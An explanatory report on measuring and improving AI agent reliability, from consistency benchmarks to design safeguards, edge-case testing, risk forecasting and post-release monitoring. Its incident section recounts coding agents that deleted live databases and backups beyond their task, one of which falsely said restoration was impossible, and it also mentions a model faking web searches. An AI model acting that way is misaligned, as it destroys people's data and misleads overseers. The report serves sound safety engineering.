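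| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same sequence |
| | Resources | How much cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools return errors |
| | Environment | Accuracy kept when names and formats change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy kept when the wording changes |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
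| | Brier score | Both of these qualities together |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they occur |

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One of the two benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. People typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. The 26 checked airline tasks come from τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and succeeds only if it leaves the booking database in the expected state. Each agent attempted every task five times in its original form.

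If an agent succeeds in four of the five runs, its outcome consistency on that task is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36 out of a possible 1. Five runs give only a rough estimate, which tends to overstate the consistency of erratic agents. An agent that succeeds at a task exactly half the time should score 0, but its score averages 0.2 because five runs cannot split evenly.

The problem can also be expressed as the chance that an agent succeeds every time. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of succeeding five times in a row. Its chance of succeeding at least once in five runs is 99.999%, but that helps only someone who can check the attempts and keep a good one. An airline that receives the same kind of request all day needs every run to succeed.

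The two measures of actions can also give different scores. One run might look up the booking, check the fare and pay the refund, while another checks the fare first. The mix of actions is identical, so it scores 1, but the order scores only 0.33 because turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of three positions. A different order may be harmless, but it makes the agent's work harder to audit.

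For safety, a language model read the record of each run and graded any violations, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 4 tasks out of 100, with three low-severity violations and one high-severity violation. The average weight is 0.44, so the safety score is 1 − 0.04 × 0.44, or about 0.98. That score is nearly perfect even if the high-severity violation exposed a stranger's passport details. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions.

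### Why identical runs differ

The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could, so that the model always picked its most likely next token. Runs still differed, mainly because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it rounds back to 1,000 both times. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they still round, and the order in which they add depends on how a server groups one customer's request with others and schedules the work.

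The resulting rounding differences are tiny and usually change nothing. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference this small can change which one the model picks. The model may then call a different tool, which returns different data.

Agents also face variation from outside the model. GAIA's tasks use the live web, where pages change, and τ-bench's simulated customer can word its replies differently from run to run. An airline can't remove all this variation by changing the temperature, and reasoning models don't let users set it, so the researchers ran those models on default settings. The researchers warn that their zero-temperature results may overstate the consistency of agents that run at higher temperatures.

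### What the measurements found

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low across the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. Agents chose similar types of action each time but took them in different orders.

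The overall score may understate progress because two of its parts, robustness to faults and robustness to changed environments, were near their maximum for most models. Together, these two parts make up two-ninths of the score.

High scores for fault handling also need careful interpretation. The researchers gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, but the test is easier than that because most faults never reach the agent. In their published pseudocode, the program that triggers the fault then retries the call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.105) return an error to the agent. An agent that makes ten calls per task would meet an error on about 19% of its tasks.

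Nine in ten of the faults were also easy to recognise, such as a timeout or a message about too many requests. The others returned truncated, malformed or empty data, which can be harder to handle. For example, an empty list of flights could mean that the search failed or that there are no flights. When the environment changed, the agents on the airline tasks received tool descriptions that matched the new names. In a real migration, the data may change while the documentation stays the same.

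Paraphrases hurt performance more than faults did. They imitated hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Their effect varied widely between models. Most leading models coped well on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. This is probably because an airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading often still leads to the same booking change. On the open web, a slight misreading can lead to a different search, different pages and eventually a different answer.

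Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination did not improve on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. It improved on the airline tasks, but from a very low level. Most models were no more accurate on the airline tasks they were most confident about than on a random selection of them. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

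Recent models broke fewer rules, and most violations were not severe. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. These results depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, an older model that also makes mistakes.

The researchers list several other limits. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. Each used a single scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools, and a different one could produce a different profile. The choice of measures is also subjective, and some of the qualities they measure aren't always desirable. For example, a brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time is consistent but not very useful. The newest models tested date from April and May 2026, so the study doesn't cover the current generation.

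### Would more capable agents make this unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that current agents are far from perfect and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. This is their reply to the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway, which resembles the mastery argument about rewording. They accept the objection for perfect accuracy, since an agent that always succeeds is consistent by definition.

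If average accuracy is A, outcome consistency is at least (2A − 1)². This minimum is 0.16 at 70% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Measuring consistency separately therefore adds less information as agents approach perfect accuracy.

The severity of agents' mistakes needs to be measured separately from their accuracy, however capable they become. An agent with 99% accuracy would still get 200 of an airline's 20,000 daily requests wrong, and the accuracy figure doesn't show whether those are misspelt names or cancelled holidays. An agent that makes fewer mistakes may also receive broader permissions and less supervision, which makes each remaining mistake more harmful.

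### When events don't wait for the agent

Both of Rabanser and colleagues' benchmarks mostly don't change on their own while the agent works. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built at Meta, simulates a smartphone with twelve apps. Its clock keeps running while a model thinks, and messages or calendar changes can arrive during a task. *ARE* (2025), which describes the underlying platform, contrasts this with VendingBench, an earlier simulation in which time advances only when the agent acts.

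In one task, the agent must message several colleagues about who should order a cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. In another, it must arrange a property viewing with a friend and update the calendar if the friend later suggests a different time. The "noise" tasks add random tool errors, changed tool definitions and distractions such as spam. A program checks every action that changes something against the actions a correct solution requires.

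The table gives the percentage of tasks that five configurations completed, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Carrying out instructions | Searching | Unclear requests | Mid-task changes | Deadlines | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 35.4 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7 | 64.2 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9 | 26.2 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 5.2 | 13.1 |
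| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 59.8 | 24.2 | 38.1 | 8.1 | 27.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 20.4 |

More reasoning raised GPT-5's scores on everything except tasks with deadlines, where its score fell from 5.2% to zero. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while the model was thinking, its score on these tasks at high effort rose from zero to 34.4%, so it could solve about a third of them, but too slowly. They recommend using quick, shallow reasoning for routine steps and saving longer reasoning for hard ones.

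Noise did more damage in Gaia2 than faults did in Rabanser and colleagues' tests. At high effort, GPT-5 averaged 48% on the five ordinary sets and 35% with noise, a retention ratio of 0.73. Claude 4 Sonnet's ratio was 0.74. These ratios are approximate because the noise tasks come from a smaller selection of the scenarios. A plausible explanation for the difference is that Gaia2 combines errors, changed tools and distractions in a single task. Model age can't explain it, because most of the 2024 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested also handled faults well.

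The scores are out of date, because all of these models are from 2025 or earlier. But newer models will also have to choose between thinking carefully and acting in time, unless they become fast enough for it not to matter. For example, an airline's agent might spend four minutes comparing alternatives for a stranded passenger while other people book the last seats.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

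Real deployments sometimes give an agent the chance to destroy a business's records, which tests like these rarely do. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with an agent from Replit when the agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to SFist (2025), the agent had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them. It then wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible, Fortune (2025) reports. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving its recovery system and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

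A similar case in April 2026 is unusually well documented because both the customer and the hosting company published accounts. The customer was PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* for Railway, which hosted the database.

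On Friday 24 April, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 through the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found that a set of login credentials didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found the access key it needed for this in an unrelated file. Crane had created that key to manage web addresses, but it gave full access to the Railway account.

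The agent sent a single deletion command, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. The volume held the live database, not just test data. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, rental businesses had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, so Crane helped them reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

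Railway then restored the data, apparently in full, by 27 April (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*, 2026). Railway kept separate disaster backups elsewhere, but the deletion had made backups look unavailable to the customer.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the access key. Crane writes that Railway's keys couldn't be limited to particular operations or environments, so every key had full power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed but admits that Railway's process didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the command the agent used took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume through the same command eleven days earlier. In the support thread about that loss, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explains that the 48-hour window applied only to the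 website.

Crane asked the agent to explain, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had broken its own safety rules. This fits the facts, but a model's explanation is generated text, not a record of what caused its behaviour. Command logs are much better evidence than such explanations, which can be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, was wrong about whether the damage it had caused was reversible.

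Reports of similar losses have continued. In February, according to the AI Incident Database, Claude Code deleted the database, automatic backups and much of the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, putting two and a half years of data at risk. Amazon's cloud service later restored a backup. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July case in which Claude Opus 5 confused a live system with a test one, and backups restored only some of the lost data. In October, Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality series.

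We can't estimate from these stories how often agents cause such damage, because nobody counts the sessions that end well and journalists prefer spectacular failures. The stories do show how the damage happens. At PocketOS, the agent had far more access than its task required, it could reach live data from a test environment, and a single command could delete both the data and the backups.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have exposed the weakness behind the Replit deletion before it happened. That is plausible only if the tests include similar situations, such as an obstacle that an agent could remove by deleting something. According to Crane, Railway's chief executive responded to the news by saying the company had tests for this. Those tests hadn't covered the combination of an old command, an overly powerful key and an agent that found the key by chance.

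### Designing for graceful degradation

Any test will miss some errors, so a well-designed system should keep the damage they cause to a minimum. The right response depends on what has failed, as these examples for the airline's assistant show.

| What goes wrong | A graceful response | The mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| A flight search times out | Wait, retry, then try another source | Reporting that there are no flights |
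| A refund request times out | Check whether the payment went through before retrying | Paying twice |
| The booking database is down | Store the request and tell the passenger | Saying that the booking is cancelled |
| Two records contradict each other | Leave both alone and ask staff | Deleting one to make them match |

*Retries* work well for brief, independent faults. If a call fails 20% of the time, three attempts all fail only 0.8% of the time. Retries don't help during an outage, when every attempt fails for the same reason, and thousands of agents retrying at once can slow the recovery. Longer pauses between attempts reduce the load. Retrying an action that changes something, such as issuing a refund, requires more care because the first attempt may have succeeded even though the reply was lost. The usual solution is to attach a unique reference to each refund, so that the payment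 system ignores any repeat with the same reference.

*Fallbacks* replace the failed part with something simpler. *Foundational Design Principles and Patterns for Building Robust and Adaptive GenAI-Native Systems* (Vandeputte, 2025) recommends keeping proven conventional software at the core and adding AI around it. In its example, a bank keeps its existing program for transfers and uses agents to spot suspicious payments. If the agents malfunction, the bank returns to the old program alone. The paper is a design proposal and reports no experiments. The airline could likewise keep an ordinary cancellation form for when its assistant fails, but this fallback would work only if the airline maintained and tested it.

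*Confirmation* requires a person to approve an irreversible step before the agent takes it. Instructing the model isn't enough, since Replit's agent and PocketOS's agent both had relevant instructions. Rabanser and colleagues note that OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the confirmation it was supposed to obtain. Crane wants the hosting company's system to require approval in a form that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to the owner. This is sound for rare, serious actions, but people who receive such messages all day will start approving them without reading.

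Delay and limited access require less of people's attention. Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours, including those an agent requests by direct command. It also offers a connection for agents with short-lived access, a fixed set of tools and a choice of which projects they may change. An agent with permission to change one project can still make the wrong change there, though it can't reach the others, so Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. Delay doesn't suit every action either. The airline can hold a cancellation for an hour, but it can't recall an email or give a passenger back a missed flight.

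*Handover to a person* is the last resort when an agent can't continue safely, and its value depends on when it happens. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal by Boris Tane, a software developer who has founded a company based on the idea. Tane wants agents to respond first when software breaks, fix what they can, and call a person only for truly new problems, after gathering the evidence. Hochstein points out that this means using extremely complex software to control other software, and expects strange failures to follow.

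The proposal also relies on the agent recognising a new problem, which the discrimination results give little reason to expect. PocketOS's agent met a problem it didn't understand and went ahead anyway. The airline should therefore have a conventional program trigger some handovers, whatever the agent's confidence. It might stop the agent after three failed calls, when a refund exceeds €500, or when the agent requests access that its task doesn't normally need. The person who takes over needs to know what the passenger asked for, which actions the agent has completed and which are still uncertain. Otherwise, staff might repeat a refund the agent has already paid.

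## How can developers anticipate inputs nobody has thought of?

Railway's tests hadn't covered the combination of events that destroyed PocketOS's data, and no developer can list every such combination, but developers can search for them methodically before release. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes how ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. The hardest situations to deal with are both unknown and unsafe. Once engineers discover one, they can fix the system, prevent the situation or arrange for a person to take over.

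### Stating the intended conditions

A developer can begin by writing down the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. For self-driving cars, engineers call this the operational design domain, which might include motorways in clear weather but exclude city streets in snow. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, extends the idea to AI in general, arguing that nobody can assess the risks of a general-purpose model across every possible use. Aviation regulators likewise certify particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general.

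Khlaaf's description covers the application, the people involved, the parts and interfaces through which harm could arise, characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at stake. Assessors then look for hazards in combinations of these elements. The airline might state that its assistant handles changes, cancellations and baggage questions for its own flights, by text, in four languages. An assessor who combines "disability" with "text interface" could then ask what happens when a passenger's dictation software turns "fifteen" into "fifty".

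The airline needs a rule for anything it forgot to list. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes a standard with two modes. A restrictive description excludes whatever it doesn't mention, while a permissive one includes it. Under a restrictive description, a question about a new kind of battery goes to staff even if nobody at the airline had thought about batteries. But many harmless requests go to staff too, and the assistant must recognize that a request is outside the list, which models do unreliably. Restricting actions is easier than restricting topics, because a conventional program can block any tool that isn't on the list.

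### Working backwards from harm

Engineers have long analysed hazards by listing a machine's parts, how each could fail and what would follow. Khlaaf argues that this method suits hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates, but not software, whose failures come from its design. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains that *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) assumes most accidents in complex software systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, without any broken component. PocketOS fits this description, since the access key and the deletion command both worked as designed.

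In STPA, analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, look for control actions that could be unsafe, and work out what might cause those actions. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies the method to products built on language models, using a checklist of six ways an action can go wrong. Here is the checklist for one of the airline assistant's actions, paying a refund.

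| Problem | What could happen | A possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The assistant cancels the booking but never pays | A daily search for cancellations without payments |
| Incorrect | It pays the wrong amount | A program recalculates the amount from the fare rules |
| Mistimed | It pays while the passenger is still deciding | Payment requires a recorded confirmation |
| Wrong order | It pays, then fails to cancel, so the passenger keeps the seat | The payment tool stays locked until the cancellation succeeds |
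| Prolonged | It keeps retrying and pays several times | Each refund has a unique reference |
| Stopped early | It refunds one of two travellers on the booking | A program compares the total with the number of tickets |

Doshi, Kang and Hong (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose turning such safeguards into formal rules about the order of tool calls and the flow of data, which software can then enforce. This is a good way to prepare for unforeseen inputs because the assistant has only a few ways to move money, and the software can block them whatever message a passenger sends. The method is weaker when the assistant's words themselves cause the harm. Air Canada's chatbot misled its customer without calling any tool that a rule could have blocked.

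STPA takes a lot of skilled labour. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, built free software that uses language models for some of the work, and they report high accuracy on analyses from real engineering projects. But a list of accurate entries can still omit an important hazard. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a tool of this kind and finds new hazards in it, such as emailing a report with unresolved errors.

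### Failures of imagination

All of this depends on people thinking of the right losses and uses. In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) suspect that developers often miss harms because they imagine too narrow a future. The phrase "failures of imagination" comes from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke.

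In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asked researchers to describe the possible harms of their work. Boyarskaya and colleagues took their evidence from the statements in 35 accepted papers. Some researchers considered only benefits to companies, or counted only war and mass disaster as harm. Others left responsibility to whoever would use the work, or said flatly that it could do no harm. The better statements named several affected groups, gave concrete examples and admitted uncertainty.

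The thinking in these statements is narrow, but the cause is harder to establish. Researchers who want to publish have little reason to dwell on harms, even ones they can easily imagine. Some consequences may also be impossible to foresee. Boyarskaya and colleagues quote the technology scholar David Collingridge on this dilemma: change is easy early on, when nobody can see the need for it, but expensive by the time the need is clear.

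They propose that developers consider more of the people a system affects, including those who never use it, as well as what its features allow people to do and the circumstances of use. They warn that general checklists can narrow developers' imagination, and want developers to consult affected people and subject experts when designing a system and when responding to problems. The airline could hold "what if" sessions with gate staff, wheelchair users and parents travelling alone with children. Participants might ask what happens if two people on one booking disagree about cancelling it, since the traveller who loses a seat may never have spoken to the assistant.

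*The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (2023) suggests teaching students about past failures so that they recognise similar ones in new products.

*Farsight* (2024) is a rare experimental test of a remedy. The tool, also called Farsight, uses a language model to suggest possible uses of a developer's product, the people affected and potential harms, and shows these alongside reports of past incidents. The researchers recruited 42 people at Google with experience of writing prompts. Each participant spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms from an email summariser. They then practised on a different product with either Farsight, a lighter version of it or a conventional written guide. Afterwards, they listed harms from an article summariser without help.

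People named an average of 2.42 more harms after using Farsight than before, and 3.00 more after using the lighter version. The number barely changed with the written guide (−0.14). People also thought less about technical faults and more about who would use the product and how. But experts who didn't know which tool people had used rated the new harms as no more likely or severe than the earlier ones. These ratings are weak evidence, because the experts agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance.

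The experiment shows that practice with examples makes people list more harms. It didn't test whether those harms later occurred or whether the developers built safer products. It also didn't test consulting affected people, which would help most if the problem is that developers don't know how others live. Many participants found it hardest to imagine how different people would use a product, and one remarked that edge cases often emerge only when you work with the product.

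### Searching for edge cases

In exploratory testing, people use the product without a script and follow up anything odd. A tester might start cancelling a trip, switch to Portuguese, then ask to keep the return flight. AI companies often call this "red teaming", but Khlaaf points out that in security the term means a staged attack on an organisation's defences, and that probing a model for unknown failures is closer to stress testing. People are good at noticing strange answers, but they are slow, and testers from one office tend to try similar things.

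Models can produce far more test cases. Hodge and colleagues, in an October paper, built a generator that uses the results of each round to choose the next. It runs on a laptop and works as follows:

1. A language model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, reads descriptions of the system, its environment, its safety requirements and the task. It writes four scenarios at a time in a fixed format, which ordinary software checks.
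2. A second model, Nemotron 3 33B, criticises each scenario, and Qwen revises it. The team used a different model for this because Qwen was biased when it reviewed its own work.
3. A simulator runs each revised scenario 50 times and records successes, collisions and other results.
4. A conventional program reads the results. If the system succeeded in 45 runs or fewer, had more than 24 collisions, or completed less than three-quarters of its route on average, the program asks Qwen for similar scenarios. Otherwise, it asks for something unlike the recent ones.

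The system under test was a simulated robot, not a generative model. It had learned by trial and error to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. The test used 512 generated scenarios and two sets of 512 random ones. The robot succeeded in 82.0% and 79.6% of runs on the random sets. It succeeded less often on the generated set and hit more obstacles. In one of the worst scenarios, with obstacles crowded around the starting point, it had 89 collisions in 50 runs.

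Some of the extra failures may reflect crowded rooms and long routes rather than well-chosen layouts, because the generator usually used the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, whereas both random methods varied these numbers (one used 1 to 10 obstacles, the other 5 to 10). A random set with ten obstacles and 20 tiles would have settled this. Some generated scenarios also broke the rules by including more than ten obstacles. The generator covered a narrower range of layouts than the random methods, so Hodge and colleagues recommend using it alongside random testing.

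The airline could do something similar, using a test copy of its booking database in place of the robot's room and a model to simulate the passenger. However, wrong answers to unfamiliar requests are harder to recognise than collisions.

### Rehearsal and limited release

A developer with an existing service can also replay real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

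When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Replay's worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the replay environment and the live service, and less from changes in what users asked.

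Replaying old conversations finds only the failures that those conversations can trigger. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. An airline launching its first assistant could replay customers' chats with human staff, although people may write differently to a machine.

The last step is to release the system to a few people, with close monitoring and a way to stop it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added safeguards and restored limited access. Employees aren't typical customers, though, and a small release is slow to reveal rare problems. If the airline starts with 1% of its 20,000 daily requests,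 a type of request that makes up 1 in 10,000 will appear about once every 50 days.

### What can passed tests establish about the unseen?

Suppose the assistant passes 3,000 test cases without a single failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of such a perfect result would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

A higher failure rate would make the result even less likely, so the airline can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. It can't rule out 0.1% itself, which would mean 20 failures a day. In general, n passes without a failure give a limit of roughly 3/n, so showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about 3 million passes. The limit holds only if the cases are a random sample of what passengers send, so passing 3,000 cases from an edge-case generator doesn't establish it for real traffic, though that result may be more impressive.

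A second calculation estimates how often the airline will see new types of conversation. Suppose staff sort 2,000 logged conversations by type and find that 60 are the only example of their type. Then about 60/2,000, or 3%, of future conversations will be of types missing from the log. The reason is that if staff removed each conversation in turn, its type would be missing from the other 1,999 in 60 cases. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it to Turing.

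Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, use it to estimate the chance that a user will meet a software defect that testing missed. On average it overstates the risk, because a type seen only once may still be a common one, so they call it an upper bound. But the estimate can be too low in a particular sample. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it was at least as high as the true figure only 53% of the time. The airline should therefore treat 3% as a reasonable estimate and allow that the true figure could be higher.

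The figure also depends on how staff define a type. If "baggage question" is one type, the question about the new battery doesn't count as new, but if every item of baggage is its own type, far more than 60 conversations will be unique. A new type isn't necessarily a failure, because the assistant may handle it well.

The sample again has to come from real use. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the same estimate for machine-generated test inputs, where it gives the chance that the next input will reveal something new. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that this chance reflects how the generator works, not how people use the software.

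Both calculations assume that future inputs come from the same mix as past ones. If a battery recall suddenly changes what passengers ask about, the 3,000 passes and the 3% apply only to the earlier mix of requests.

### Forecasting the worst request

A simple count of passes treats a narrow escape the same as a safe answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the narrow escapes. For each test request, they estimate the probability p that the model's reply will show the unwanted behaviour, even if it hasn't done so yet. They convert this to a score,

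ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. When they plot the highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, the points often lie close to a straight line. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to much larger numbers of requests.

For example, suppose that one request in 100 scores at least −2 and one in 1,000 scores at least −1.5. The score rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in the number of requests, so one request in 100,000 should score at least −0.5. Converted back to probabilities, these scores mean that the worst request in 1,000 produces a wrong refund about 1% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 is forecast to do so about 19% of the time.

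Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on model-written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the misses could be very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

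These experiments mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation, and never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. They also drew the test and deployment requests from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real users' toxic messages and forecast the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven language models they tested.

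They explain that the line describes only the kinds of input in the test set. If a rare and riskier kind is missing, its scores can lie far above the line, and no forecasting method based only on common inputs can correct for this. For example, a thousand routine baggage questions may reveal little about how the assistant handles a question about a new battery.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, then train the model so that forecasts based on the test set match the results in the simulated deployment. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and typically by a factor of 3.3 on the toxic messages. The training still needs examples of the rare inputs or something similar.

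*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) avoids extrapolation by making an unsafe version of the model that misbehaves more often, then using it to estimate how rarely the original does. The method estimates the risk from a given request, so somebody still has to think of the request. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) tested twelve models for extreme use of computing resources and found that the estimated risk varied substantially with both the model and the mix of prompts. The airline would therefore need a new forecast whenever its supplier updated the model or its passengers began asking about different things.

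## How do developers detect and respond to failures after release?

Forecasts and tests made before release go out of date when a model or its users change, so developers also have to find failures in live use. The usual steps are logging, detection, triage, containment, repair and retesting. Every step is harder when the output is free text, mainly because a wrong reply can look just like a right one.

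### From signal to remedy

*Logging* means recording enough to reconstruct a failure. For a conventional program, the input and an error code are often enough. The airline's assistant may answer the same message differently another time, so its log must also include the model version, the developer's instructions, the documents it retrieved, every tool call and the reply. These records contain names, travel plans and medical details, and the privacy rules that protect them also slow the search for faults.

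*Detection* often relies on measuring drift, a change over time in what goes into a system or what comes out. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), monitoring tools for language models have settled on two standard statistics. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test suits continuous quantities such as response time, and looks for the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions. The population stability index (PSI) suits categories:

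PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share).

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI above 0.25 signals a major change. Suppose questions about batteries make up 1 in 10,000 of the airline's requests. If a recall pushes them to 5%, the PSI is about 0.31, which is above the threshold. If they only become ten times as common, the PSI is about 0.002, far below it. The index is therefore good at detecting large shifts, such as a surge in cancellations during a storm, but poor at detecting trouble with rare requests.

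Outputs are harder to monitor. The airline can track the length of replies, the refusal rate and the share of conversations that go to staff, but none of these measures whether the replies are correct. Complaints help the airline find wrong refunds, but they help much less when a passenger believes a wrong baggage limit.

*Triage* means working out how serious a failure is, how many people it affects and what caused it. A single bad reply may be a chance result, and a fault may not recur when an engineer tries to reproduce it. A fault that appears in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of never appearing in 20 attempts (0.95²⁰).

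The airline starts with *containment*, limiting the harm before it can fully explain the failure. It can go back to the previous version or restrict the current one, for example by switching off the refund tool. Going back is possible only if the old version is still available, and the airline may not control that if it rents the model.

Repair is slower because there is seldom a faulty line of code to correct. New instructions or further training can also change behaviour that developers meant to leave alone. The new test that should stop the failure from returning has to check a property of the reply, such as the refunded amount, over many wordings and repeated runs, because comparing the reply with a stored one isn't enough. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends grouping such checks by type of risk and running them whenever the model changes. In a small manual trial with Claude models,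 database and login functions stayed stable from one model to the next. Tasks that required structured data changed more, and some models added explanations although the prompt asked for code only. An overall correctness score could easily hide these additions, which would break software that expects only code.

### Do models change under the same name?

A customer can run those checks at the right time only if it knows that the model has changed. Providers of rented models typically offer fixed versions, which implies that the same name will keep delivering the same model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to check. They send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Rounding makes these numbers wobble from request to request, so the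 team averages many samples and calculates

S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|.

To test whether S is larger than chance would produce, they repeatedly shuffle the samples between the two periods and count how often the resulting gap is at least as large as S.

The first test used 290 deliberately altered versions of five small models. The method's discrimination between altered and unaltered models was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a 100-question algebra test. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents with the single-letter method and $332 with the algebra test.

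The team then monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They flagged a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints over a combined 42.8 years of observation, or 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If that rate were constant, a customer using one endpoint for a year would have a 58% chance (1 − e^−0.86) of at least one suspected change.

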